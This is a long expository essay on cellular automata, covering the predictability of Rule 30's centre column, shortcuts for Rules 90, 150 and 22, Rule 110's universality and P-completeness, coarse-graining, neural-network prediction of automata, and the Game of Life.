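Starting from one black cell, the first six steps are as follows, with dots for the white cells that the pattern has not yet reached:

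```
step 0    . . . . . . 1 . . . . . .
step 1    . . . . . 1 1 1 . . . . .
step 2    . . . . 1 1 0 0 1 . . . .
step 3    . . . 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 . . .
step 4    . . 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 . .
step 5    . 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 .
step 6    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1
                      ^
```

The marked cell was black at step 1, so its colour at step 2 is the opposite of its left neighbour's at step 1. That neighbour was black, so the cell turns white. The colours down the marked column are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, and the next four are 0, 1, 1, 0. Most of the research on Rule 30 concerns this centre column.

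Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, admits that he at first expected such a simple rule to make a simple pattern. After 300 steps there are regular stripes towards the left, but much of the rest looks random. This surprise differs from that of the Fibonacci sequence, where people mainly underestimate how large the terms become. The width of the Rule 30 pattern is easy to predict because it grows by two cells at every step, but the arrangement of colours is hard to predict.

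Some features of the pattern are nevertheless predictable. MathWorld lists the number of black cells in successive rows, beginning 1, 3, 3, 6, 4, 9, 5, 12, 7, and reports that the number at step $n$ stays close to $n$. Row one million should therefore have roughly a million black cells, about half of its width. Individual cells near the right edge are also easy to predict. The last cell of every row is black, and the one before it is black at odd steps and white at even steps, so it is white at step one million.

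The colours further in also repeat, with longer periods. At the eighth place from the right edge, they repeat every 32 steps. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, proves that the colours at the $m$th place from the right edge repeat with a period of at least $m/2$, so the periods grow without limit. They also grow without limit on the left side, though the proved minimum there is much smaller. These periods do not give the colours of the centre column, because the centre cell is $n+1$ places from the right edge at step $n$, so each step puts it at a new place with its own, generally longer, period.

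### Rule 90 and other short rules with shortcuts

Rule 90 is simpler still to state, because it ignores the centre cell:

$$\text{new cell} = \text{left XOR right}$$

Starting from one black cell, Rule 90 produces the rows 1, 101, 10001, 1010101 and 100000001, where each 1 is a black cell. The last of these, step 4, has only two black cells, and each then produces a copy of the triangle formed by the first four rows. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, points out that each part of the figure resembles the whole.

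Rule 90 has an exact formula for every cell. In Pascal's triangle, each entry is the sum of the two above it, and Rule 90 colours a cell black exactly where the matching entry is odd. The number of black cells at step $n$ is 2 raised to the number of 1s in $n$'s binary form. One million has seven 1s in binary, so a minute's work with a pencil shows that the row at step one million has $2^7 = 128$ black cells among its roughly two million.

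Rule 90 keeps its shortcut when the starting row is a random mixture of black and white. After 1,024 steps, a cell is black if the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right have different colours, and white if they match. The same method works for any power of two, with the distance equal to the number of steps, and combining powers covers every other number of steps. One million is the sum of seven powers of two, so the colour of a cell after a million steps depends on only 128 starting cells. The pattern from a random start looks disordered, so someone judging by appearance would wrongly expect Rule 90 to be as hard to predict as Rule 30.

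The shortcut exists because XOR behaves like addition when only odd and even matter. A forecaster can work out the effect of each black cell separately and add the results. Writing $p$, $q$ and $r$ for the left, centre and right cells, and keeping only the remainder after division by 2, Rule 30 becomes

$$p + q + r + qr$$

The product $qr$ means the cells can't be treated separately, because the effect of one cell depends on its neighbour. Without the product, the formula describes Rule 150, for which, as Wolfram notes, ordinary algebra gives a complete theory. Rule 150's centre column is black throughout. In the next column, with rows numbered from 1, a cell is black exactly when its row number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. One million in binary ends in six zeros, so the millionth row has a white cell there.

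A product in the formula does not always rule out a shortcut, though. Under Rule 22, a cell becomes black if exactly one of the three cells was black, which gives the formula $p + q + r + pqr$. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz, 2026) gives an exact formula for the whole pattern that Rule 22 produces from one black cell. The pattern has 8 black cells at step 100 and 24 at step 101. At every even step the black cells lie at least four places apart, and at the next step each becomes a separate group of three. Because of this spacing, the next even row is the one that simple addition would give. A random starting row would not have this spacing, so the formula applies only to Rule 22 started from one black cell. Nobody has found anything similar for Rule 30.

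### Wolfram's survey of the 256 rules

Wolfram ran all 256 rules in the early 1980s and later sorted automata into four classes by their behaviour from random starting rows. In Class 1, the row soon becomes uniform, as under Rule 254, which turns every cell black. In Class 2, it settles into separate small structures that stay fixed or repeat. In Class 3, which includes Rules 30, 90 and 22, it looks random indefinitely. In Class 4, order and disorder mix, and small structures travel along the row and collide. The best-known Class 4 automaton is Rule 110, which is universal.

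The classes are based on how patterns look, and their boundaries are vague. Chan-López and Martín-Ruiz describe Class 2 as the class of nested patterns, which would fit Rule 90 when it starts from one black cell but not from a random row. A rule's class is also a poor guide to whether it has a shortcut, since Rules 30 and 90 are in the same class but only Rule 90 has a known shortcut.

Very few of the rules look complicated when they start from a single black cell. By the count in *A New Kind of Science*, ten of the 256 give patterns that seem largely random. These are rules 30, 45 and 73, together with versions that swap left and right or black and white. Rule 110 and its three equivalents give patterns that combine regular and irregular parts. The patterns from the other 242 die out, repeat, or form nested figures like Rule 90's. The common-sense expectation that every elementary rule gives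 a regular pattern is therefore right about 19 times in 20, though the literature is mostly about the exceptions.

Wolfram also tried automata with more colours and other kinds of simple program. He found much the same range of behaviour and concluded that complexity has a low threshold. Rules below it can produce only simple patterns, and making rules longer once they have passed it adds nothing fundamentally more complex. Rule 30 passes it with only eight bits. Like his Principle of Computational Equivalence, this claim would undercut Akman's inference from longer rules to less predictable behaviour. However, Wolfram's evidence is a large collection of pictures whose complexity he judged mostly by eye. He did not measure how much work forecasting each rule would take, and Rule 90 shows that how complex a pattern looks can differ from how hard it is to predict.

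### The three prize problems

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30, starting from one black cell. The prizes are worth $10,000 each:

1. Does the column ever start to repeat itself for good?
2. Are black and white equally common in the long run?
3. Does finding the $n$th cell always take an amount of work at least proportional to $n$?

All three remain open. On the first, no repetition has appeared in a computer run of a billion steps, but the column could still start repeating later. Wolfram found an automaton with four colours whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then keeps one colour for at least a million. A more extreme case comes from number theory, where a standard estimate of how many primes there are below $n$ is too high for every $n$ that anyone has checked. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan believed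 that it always would be, but mathematicians have since proved that it is too low for some $n$ below $10^{317}$.

The centre column of Rule 30 could become regular if the regular region on the left of the pattern spread across it. Over the first 100,000 steps, the boundary of that region moved away from the centre by about a quarter of a cell per step, with random-looking fluctuations. Wolfram thinks a fluctuation is unlikely ever to bring the boundary back across the centre, but he has no proof.

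The strongest general result on this question is more than 30 years old. In 1986 the mathematician Erica Jen proved that at most one column of the pattern can ever become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that Rule 30 also works sideways:

$$\text{left} = \text{new cell XOR (centre OR right)}$$

Two neighbouring columns therefore determine the column to their left, and so every column beyond it. Suppose both repeat every $p$ steps from step $T$ onwards. Then every column further left must do so too. A column more than $T + p$ places to the left of the centre is still white from step $T$ to step $T + p$, so if it repeats every $p$ steps, it must stay white for ever. But the left edge of the pattern is always black, and it reaches that column later. So two neighbouring columns cannot both be periodic, and a similar argument covers columns that are further apart. The argument does not rule out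 a single periodic column, which could be the centre one.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026), a preprint from September, proves that no column can become permanently black or permanently white if the automaton starts with a finite number of black cells. This rules out the simplest kind of repetition. Suppose that a column is white from some step on. Running the rule sideways then fixes every colour to the left of the column at that step. If the first black cell on the right is $m$ places away, there must be a black cell $m$ places away on the left, and one at every odd distance beyond that. The row would need infinitely many black cells, but a row that grew from a finite number of black cells has only finitely many. A column that stayed black would force the column to its left to stay white, which the same argument excludes. Condrey acknowledges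 that Jen (1986) had already ruled out the permanently black column.

The proof is short enough to follow by hand, although the computer-checked version covers only parts of it. Condrey also found that if all the black cells in the starting row lie within $w$ places of a column, that column can keep its first colour for at most $w + 2$ rows. The result depends on the details of Rule 30, since under Rule 90 the centre column is white for ever after the first row. For Rule 30, nobody has yet ruled out a column that eventually alternates between black and white, the next simplest case, or one that settles into any longer period.

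The second question has only numerical evidence behind it. These are Wolfram's counts:

| Cells in the column | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 481 | 519 |
| 10,000 | 5,032 | 4,968 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,768 | 499,232 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,025,038 | 499,974,962 |

After a billion cells, black leads by about 50,000. Fair coin tosses would typically give a lead of around 32,000 one way or the other, so this lead is unremarkable. All of the more than four million possible sequences of 22 colours appear within the first 59 million cells.

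If a fair coin decides the colour of every cell in the starting row, each new cell is equally likely to be black or white. The proof relies on the fact that changing the left neighbour always changes the new cell, whatever the centre and right cells are. It does not settle what happens from a single black cell on a white row, because it only describes the average over all starting rows. Similarly, mathematicians have known since the 1760s that the digits of π never settle into a repeating cycle, but they still cannot prove that all ten digits are equally common.

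The third question is about shortcuts. A cell's colour can affect only itself and its immediate neighbours at the next step, so to find the centre cell at step $n$ it is enough to compute a diamond of cells. The diamond starts at the single black cell, is widest halfway down, and narrows to the centre cell at step $n$. It contains about $n^2/2$ cell updates, or 501,000 for $n = 1{,}000$. Computing complete rows takes about twice as many. Either way, the work grows with the square of $n$, so a forecast ten times further ahead takes a hundred times as much work. Even with the diamond, the billionth cell takes about half a billion billion updates.

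Only a small fraction of conceivable patches of colour can occur in the pattern, and Wolfram expects that somebody could use this to bring the work below $n^2$. The prize question is whether the work can be brought below $n$, a far greater saving, which he strongly suspects is impossible. For many years his company's software used Rule 30 to generate random numbers. He has tried statistical tests, and has tried to train neural networks to compute the column faster, without success, but these failures are evidence only about the methods he tried.

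Mathematicians can prove very little about the minimum work required. A program must at least read the binary digits of $n$, which takes about 20 operations when $n$ is one million, while a known method takes 500 billion. No theorem excludes a shortcut as good as Rule 90's, so the computational irreducibility of Rule 30 is a conjecture. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal, and even that proof would not settle the question, because universality concerns what the rule can do from suitable starting rows, and the prize concerns one very plain starting row.

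Nersissian has excluded a narrow family of shortcuts. Some sequences that look irregular can be produced by a tiny machine that computes term $n$ by reading the binary digits of $n$ one at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. The Thue–Morse sequence, which depends on whether $n$ has an odd or even number of 1s in binary, needs just two states. Nersissian compared stretches of the first 131,072 cells of Rule 30's centre column and showed that a machine that reads the digits from last to first would need at least 8,191 states to produce the column. A larger machine of this type might still produce it, and the result does not cover most computer programs, which are of other types.

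Some papers claim a complete solution. *Rule 30 Resolved*, posted on the open repository Zenodo in March 2026, announces a "structural resolution" of the automaton based on a theory of energy and stability. No independent mathematician appears to have confirmed it. Condrey, writing six months later, treats the first prize problem as open, and Nersissian does not claim to answer any of the three.

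### Forecasters with a limited view

Everything so far concerns what mathematics and computers can do with full knowledge of the rule and the starting row. Akman's claim was about common sense, and there is little evidence on that. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can forecast Rule 30, so the usual statement that its behaviour defies intuition is based on reports from Wolfram and others who were surprised by it.

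In the nearest study of the elementary automata, *Predicting Cellular Automata* (2010), Jameson Toole and Scott Page gave an artificial agent only local information about an automaton and tested how well the agent could predict a later state. Class 1 rules were highly predictable, but most rules in Classes 3 and 4 were not. Class 2 rules varied widely in predictability, depending on whether their patterns ran vertically or horizontally. Toole and Page also let small groups of agents vote, and the results led them to warn about the limits of collective wisdom in complex environments.

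Their agents' failures were due more to the narrow view than to the rules. Under Rule 90, a cell's colour after $n$ steps depends on starting cells as far as $n$ places away. If the starting row is random, an agent that sees just a cell and its two neighbours can only guess that cell's colour two or more steps later. The same is true under Rule 30, so the two rules are equally unpredictable for such an agent. However, a forecaster who could see the entire row would need to look at only two cells to predict a cell's colour after 1,024 steps of Rule 90.

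In 1985 Wolfram proposed a cipher that ran Rule 30 on a closed ring of cells from a secret starting row and used the successive colours of one cell to scramble a message. An eavesdropper who obtained part of this sequence would know the rule but not the starting row. The sequence had passed many tests of randomness, but in 1991 the cryptographers Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed how to recover the starting row by running the rule sideways. Their method worked on small computers for rings of up to 300 to 500 cells.

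A 2020 experiment called Track-A-Mole tested how well people could predict patterns generated by short computer programs. People learned many of the patterns from only a few observations. The programs did not include Rule 30, so the result does not show that anyone could learn its centre column. It does count against the broad version of Akman's claim, that the output of a simple program is inherently hard for people to predict. People can often work out a short rule from examples when its output is regular, and most of the 256 elementary rules produce regular output from a single black cell.

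## Rule 110 and prediction at a coarser scale

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is hard to predict. For Rule 110, another of the 256 elementary automata, mathematicians do have proofs, although these cover less than people often claim. The rule's table is:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

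A white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Otherwise the cell keeps its colour. Starting from one black cell, the pattern grows only to the left, and its first rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001.

From a random starting row, much of the pattern soon settles into a regular background that repeats the 14 cells 00010011011111. This background shifts four cells to the left each step, so after seven steps it has moved 28 cells, twice the length of the repeating block, and looks the same as before. Small structures called gliders travel through it. One kind moves two cells to the right every three steps, another moves eight cells to the left every 30 steps, and some stay where they are. When two gliders meet, they may pass through each other or turn into something else, depending on their kinds and exact spacing.

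### How gliders carry out a computation

Matthew Cook used the gliders as signals to prove that Rule 110 is universal, as Wolfram had conjectured in 1985. He presented the proof in 1998 but did not publish it until 2004, after a legal dispute with Wolfram's company, which had employed him. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides the proof into two results. The first is that a universal cyclic tag system exists, and the second is that Rule 110 can imitate a large class of cyclic tag systems, including a universal one.

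A cyclic tag system is a relative of the tag systems that Celaya and Ruskey encoded in a number sequence. It has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of other such strings. At each step it deletes the string's first digit. If that digit was a 1, it adds the current list entry to the end of the string; otherwise it adds nothing. Then it moves to the next entry, returning to the first after the last. With the list 11, 0 and the starting string 1, the string becomes 11, then 10, 011, 11 and 111.

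In Cook's construction, stationary gliders in the middle of the row represent the string, and the spaces between them distinguish the 0s from the 1s. The entries of the list arrive from the right as an endless series of gliders, with a separator before each entry. When a separator reaches the string, it destroys the first digit. A destroyed 0 leaves a structure that blocks the entry behind the separator, while a destroyed 1 leaves a structure that lets the entry through to the far end of the string. There, gliders arriving from the left at regular intervals turn the entry into new stationary digits.

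All this requires a carefully prepared starting row. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes it as a central pattern with one pattern repeating endlessly to its left and another to its right. The proof therefore does not show what Rule 110 does from a single black cell or a typical random row. Cook had specified how to encode the input, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* adds how long a user must wait for the result and how to decode it.

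Because Rule 110 is universal, some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable. The standard undecidable question is whether a program will ever stop, but Rule 110 never stops, so the question must instead be whether some visible event will occur. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives an example from Cook's work. No program can correctly determine, for every possible middle part of the starting row, whether a certain kind of glider, labelled F, will ever appear.

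### What P-completeness rules out

Forecasts up to a fixed number of steps ahead are always possible, but they may take a lot of work. Finding the colour of one cell after $t$ steps by running the rule from an arbitrary starting row takes $t^2$ updates. A computer with one processor for each cell could update a whole row at once, but it would still need $t$ rounds. Rule 90 has a much faster parallel shortcut. A cell's colour after a million steps depends on 128 starting cells, and processors that combine them in pairs need seven rounds.

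Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that the prediction problem for Rule 110 is P-complete, as *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are inherently sequential, meaning that no practical number of processors could solve them in a number of parallel steps bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. This conjecture, $P \neq NC$, is unproved. If it is true, every P-complete problem is inherently sequential, and Rule 110 has no shortcut like Rule 90's that works for every starting row.

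Rule 110's universality did not by itself rule out an exponential shortcut for predicting it. As Cook recounts, people first assumed that his construction needed exponential time, so that simulating $t$ steps of a computer might take about $2^t$ steps of Rule 110. Predicting those $2^t$ steps in $t$ rounds would then have been no faster than running the original computer. Neary and Woods showed that polynomial time is enough. An exponential shortcut for Rule 110 would therefore speed up every computation in P, which is impossible if the conjecture is true.

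*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from Rule 110's universality that finding a cell's state requires simulating each step "in sequence, without shortcuts". This is too strong, because even if the conjecture is true, it concerns the hardest starting rows and excludes only drastic savings. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* also describes automata deliberately designed to take $n^k$ steps to do what a computer does in $n$. Predicting them is still P-complete, but with $k = 2$, a forecaster who recognised the encoded computation could run a thousand steps of the computer instead of a million steps of the automaton.

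### Attempts to define irreducibility

Computational irreducibility can be defined in several ways, depending on how one interprets Wolfram's phrase "as many steps". Tabatabaei Ghomi compares some of these definitions using his example of dividing bacteria, which a program can count by adding them one at a time, by doubling or by repeated squaring.

One definition, which he attributes to the mathematician Rudy Rucker, calls a process irreducible if no closed formula gives its result. The bacteria's growth has such a formula, $2^n$. Even without it, a program could reach generation 30 with 30 doublings instead of a billion additions, so a process with no formula can still have a shortcut. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, adds that "formula" has no precise meaning until someone specifies which operations it may contain.

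Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye therefore based their definition on programs and running times. Suppose $f(n)$ is the state of a system at step $n$. A step-by-step program writes out $f(1)$ to $f(n)$ in order. Another program follows nearly the same path if it produces a series of intermediate results and a short calculation can turn each of them into the corresponding state. "Short" means, roughly, no longer than the average time per step of the fastest step-by-step program. The function $f$ is irreducible if every program that computes it has to follow such a path, in which case no program can be faster than the best step-by-step one.

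Under this definition the growth of the bacteria is reducible. Repeated squaring calculates the number of bacteria in generation 30 by going through generations 2, 3, 6, 7, 14 and 15, without calculating the number in generation 20. Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that if adding and doubling were the only possible methods, doubling would count as irreducible, because adding, the slower method, passes through the same totals.

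The definition is precise enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it, but nobody has proved that any function satisfies it. Zwirn calls the existence of irreducible functions an open problem and lists Rule 110 as an unproved candidate. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), however, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld call Rule 110 the only elementary automaton proven to be irreducible. They use the word differently from Zwirn, inferring irreducibility from universality, and in a later paper they treat "irreducible" and "undecidable" as interchangeable.

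Zwirn also distinguishes irreducibility from surprise. A being that could run several thousand steps of an automaton in its head would probably not be surprised by the result, but it would still have to run those steps to get it.

Under another definition, a process is irreducible if predicting it is intractable, meaning NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is finding the shortest round trip through 100 towns. He cites an estimate that this would take $10^{62}$ centuries even if every atom in the universe were a processor. The estimate must assume that the computer checks every route, because specialised programs have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points. Good approximations are easier to find, and in one experiment he mentions, an amoeba found them in a time proportional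 to the size of the problem. Predicting $t$ steps of Rule 110 takes only $t^2$ updates, so it is not intractable in this sense.

Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks that undecidability comes closest to what Wolfram meant, but he objects that irreducibility on any of these definitions rules out only prediction that covers every case, extends over unlimited time or is fully precise. Undecidability does leave prediction possible in many individual cases. He is also right about time, because comparisons of running times describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit, and the slower method in the long run can be faster at first. For example, a wasteful doubling program might use 100 operations per generation. It would need 900 operations for nine generations, while adding the bacteria one at a time would need only 511. But the doubling program already needs fewer operations by the tenth generation, so this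 part of the objection may be of little help to a forecaster. The part about precision matters more, and his main evidence for it comes from coarse-graining.

### Coarse-graining by hand

Coarse-graining an automaton means dividing its row into blocks, replacing each block with a simpler summary, and predicting only the summaries. It works if the summaries follow a rule that does not depend on the discarded details.

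Rule 146 is a good example because its patterns look random. A cell becomes black if all three cells were black, or if the centre cell was white and exactly one of its neighbours was black. Divide the row into blocks of three cells, and call a block black only if all its cells are black. Three steps of Rule 146 then amount to one step of a much simpler rule for the blocks. This is Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. With white cells on either side of the ones shown, a short example runs:

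```
            cells                    summary
step 0      010 111 111 111 001      0 1 1 1 0
step 1      100 011 111 110 110
step 2      010 101 111 100 000
step 3      000 000 111 010 000      0 0 1 0 0
```

The summary works because, under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were black at the start. The forecast is always correct, even though it does not depend on how the cells are arranged inside any block that is not entirely black.

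However, the forecast soon contains almost no information. In a random starting row, one block in eight is black. The proportion falls to one in 512 after three steps and one in 32,768 after six. The summary then correctly predicts white nearly everywhere, while the individual cells still look random.

Rule 184 has a more useful summary. The rule is a simple model of single-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves one place to the right if the space ahead is empty. If a forecaster records only the number of cars in each block of two cells, the resulting automaton has three colours and an exact rule of its own. It shows empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams, but not the exact position of every car. For many purposes, a forecaster would care more about the jams than about those positions.

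### Israeli and Goldenfeld's search

In the same 2004 paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for summaries of all 256 elementary rules. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives a fuller account and describes their method. For a block size $N$, they calculated what $N$ steps of the rule do to every combination of three neighbouring blocks, then tried different labellings of the blocks. A labelling works only if replacing a block with another that has the same label never changes the label of the result.

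With two labels and blocks of up to four cells, they could test every labelling (65,534 for blocks of four). They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with only two blocks sharing a label and merging more labels until any resulting inconsistency disappeared.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. They do not know whether these 16 rules have no summaries or only need larger blocks, but they suspect that a more powerful computer would find some. Rule 154 belongs to Class 2, so the method can fail even on a rule with fairly simple behaviour.

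The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule counts as soon as two possible blocks can share a label. The resulting automaton may be just as hard to predict as the original. For Rules 110 and 146, the search for summaries that lose as little information as possible eliminated these numbers of blocks:

| Cells per block | Possible blocks | Eliminated for Rule 110 | Eliminated for Rule 146 |
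|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 (2%) | 2 (3%) |
| 7 | 128 | 6 (5%) | 9 (7%) |
| 8 | 256 | 22 (9%) | 33 (13%) |
| 9 | 512 | 67 (13%) | 97 (19%) |
| 10 | 1,024 | 182 (18%) | 261 (25%) |
| 11 | 2,048 | 463 (23%) | 652 (32%) |

With blocks of 12 cells, Rule 110 loses 1,131 of 4,096 possible blocks. This shortens the description only slightly, because identifying one of the remaining 2,965 still takes about 11.5 bits instead of 12. These summaries drop only distinctions that make no difference in the long run, so they are as complex as the original automaton.

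Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a perfectly predictable summary of Rule 110. No arrangement of seven cells produces 01010 at the next step, so this pattern can appear only in the starting row. If a five-cell block counts as black when it is 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white from the first step onwards. They admit that this is trivial, and a forecaster learns from it only that 01010 will not reappear.

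Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a universal automaton with 14 colours that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik had built. It has a four-colour summary in which nothing ever changes and which shows where three kinds of persistent structure are, which is real information about a universal system. But Albert and Culik had left part of the rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld got their result by making cells keep their colour in the unspecified cases.

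Israeli and Goldenfeld call a system predictable if it has at least one predictable summary, which is too broad a definition. When they tested random automata, 10,000 for each combination of block size and number of colours, the share with some block that could never reappear approached 100% as the blocks grew. By their definition, almost every automaton would be predictable in the same trivial way as Rule 110.

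Their experiments also give some support to Akman's unstated assumption about longer rules. They generated rule tables with different amounts of regularity and found that tables a short program could write out usually led to simple behaviour, while less regular tables more often led to complex behaviour. However, they judged complexity by an automaton's class and its sensitivity to small changes, and did not measure how hard the automaton was to predict. Many of the complex automata also had summaries.

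### A reply on Wolfram's behalf

Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that irreducibility, however defined, disappears in a coarse-grained view of an automaton, but Israeli and Goldenfeld's results do not support so general a conclusion. They found no coarse-grained description of Rule 30, and the only predictable one they report for Rule 110 is trivial. Sornette, who uses Rule 110 as his example when arguing that Wolfram's message is misleading, cites the same work and also claims more than it shows.

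Tabatabaei Ghomi argues more broadly that forecasts can succeed to different degrees. He measures them with the Brier score, which in his version runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 2 for one who is always certain and always wrong. A weather forecaster who is right six days out of ten scores 0.48 if she claims 60% confidence and 0.66 if she claims 90%. By this measure, a partly successful forecast of Rule 110 may be worth little. Eight of the 14 cells in its background are black, so a forecaster who knows only this can give each cell a 57% chance of being black. That forecast scores 0.49 on the background, compared with 0.50 for treating every cell as a coin toss.

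A defender of Wolfram can also point out that he never claimed everything about an irreducible system is unpredictable. He accepts that such systems contain pockets of reducibility. In 1984, in a passage that Tabatabaei Ghomi quotes, he wrote that one long-run property of complex automata could be bounded, though not computed to any desired precision. His position requires only that forecasters cannot count on the quantity they care about being in one of these pockets.

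Universality supports this reply, because a programmer can prepare a starting row for Rule 110 in which an easily visible event, such as the appearance of an F glider, depends on the outcome of any computation she chooses. Anyone who predicts the event has also worked out its result, even if they ignored most of the cells. A coarse question can therefore be as hard as an exact one. To show that a particular quantity is predictable, someone has to find a rule for it, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did for the traffic jams.

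### Predictions by neural networks and rule-finding programs

Computers can also learn to predict automata from examples, without being given the rule. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) used transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. He drew his automata from the four billion rules in which each cell's next state depends on five cells. The network received ten successive rows of 20 cells and had to predict a later row. None of the test rules had appeared during training.

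On average, the network predicted 96% of the cells correctly in the next row and 80% two rows ahead, but less than 75% three or four rows ahead. Training it to state the rule as well raised its accuracy three and four rows ahead to about 85%. When Burtsev instead gave the network the rule, its predictions were almost perfect one and two rows ahead but still only about 75% correct three and four rows ahead, so lacking the rule was not the only obstacle.

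The networks did better when they predicted one row at a time and used each prediction to make the next. Predicting further ahead also required more layers, the successive stages of calculation inside a network. In a version trained to predict four rows at once, two layers were enough for the first row, but the second needed four, the third seven and the fourth ten. This suggests that the networks were working through the steps rather than using a shortcut. However, Burtsev chose the rules at random, so the averages do not show which rules have shortcuts.

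The P-completeness of Rule 110 is a reason to expect such a limit. A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of rounds of parallel calculation. If $P \neq NC$, no such network of practical size can predict Rule 110 arbitrarily far ahead from every starting row unless it writes out intermediate results and reads them back in.

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, each on a single elementary rule. The models learned to predict the automaton one or five steps ahead, and the researchers then tested them on reasoning puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on rules with more complex behaviour generally did better. Those trained on Rules 105, 146 and 150 did worse on the harder tasks, and the researchers suggest that such rules may be too random to predict.

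How hard a rule is for a network to learn is a poor guide to whether a shortcut exists. These rules are not especially hard mathematically. Algebra gives a complete theory of Rule 150, and Rule 105 is the same rule with the output colour reversed. In any elementary automaton, the latest row and a table with eight entries determine the next row. The models did not always use this simplest method, and many of them drew on earlier rows.

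*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the Apperception Engine, a program built at DeepMind and several universities that looks for the rule directly. It searches through sets of logical rules for the simplest set that reproduces the observations and meets certain coherence conditions. It can work from very little data, fewer than 300 bits in each test, and people can read the rules it finds. In tests that included elementary automata, it did considerably better than neural networks. A program that has found the correct rule can predict any number of steps ahead, but for Rule 110 it would still have to compute the rows in between.

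## Conway's Game of Life and Langton's ant

The word "glider" comes from the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose cells fill a plane like the squares of an endless chessboard. The British mathematician John Conway devised it, and a column by the mathematics writer Martin Gardner in *Scientific American* made it famous in October 1970. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The rule has two parts:

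- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live.
- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.

A cell can have zero to eight live neighbours, and the rule must give a result for each of these nine counts, both for live cells and for dead ones. That takes 18 bits, so Life fits easily into Akman's 32.

A row of three live cells is easy to work out by hand. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. Each end cell has only one and dies. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they become live. The result is a vertical row of three, which becomes horizontal again at the next step for the same reasons. Players call this pattern a blinker. Anyone who has worked out two steps knows its whole future, because it is horizontal at every even step and vertical at every odd one.

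The glider has five live cells and takes four steps to repeat:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. 1 . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . 1 .    1 . 1 .    . . 1 .    . 1 . .    . . 1 .
1 1 1 .    . 1 1 .    1 . 1 .    . . 1 1    . . . 1
. . . .    . 1 . .    . 1 1 .    . 1 1 .    . 1 1 1
```

At step 4 the glider has its original shape again, one cell lower and one cell further right. On an otherwise empty plane, it will have moved a million cells down and a million cells right after four million steps.

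### Five cells and 1,103 steps

There are 12 ways to join five cells edge to edge, and 11 of them soon die out or settle into a simple pattern. Gardner reports in *The Game of Life, Part I* that five die out before the fifth step, two become a stable seven-cell shape, and four each become a group of four blinkers. His original column had six dying out and three becoming blinkers. He later corrected the count, and he warned readers that it is easy to make mistakes by hand.

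The twelfth shape is the R-pentomino:

```
. 1 1
1 1 .
. 1 .
```

Conway had followed the R-pentomino, a five-cell starting pattern, for 460 steps when Martin Gardner's column on the game appeared in 1970. It had thrown off several gliders and left a lot of debris, with only a few small active regions, so he thought it might well stop. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan of Case Western Reserve University were the first to find that it settles after 1,103 steps. It leaves six gliders flying outwards, four blinkers and 15 small shapes that never change, with 116 live cells in all. The acorn, a seven-cell starting pattern, takes 5,206 steps to settle.

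Small changes to a pattern can make a large difference. Seven cells in the shape of a letter H die out at the sixth step. If the middle cell starts one place higher, the pattern takes 173 steps to settle. Even a start that a single number describes can be hard to guess from its neighbours, as Conway found when he followed straight rows of up to 20 cells:

| Cells in the row | What the row becomes |
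|---|---|
| 5 | Four blinkers |
| 6 | Nothing |
| 7 | Four beehives (a stable shape of six cells) |
| 8 | Four beehives and four blocks (squares of four cells) |
| 9 | Eight blinkers |
| 10 | A pattern that repeats every 15 steps |
| 11 | Two blinkers |
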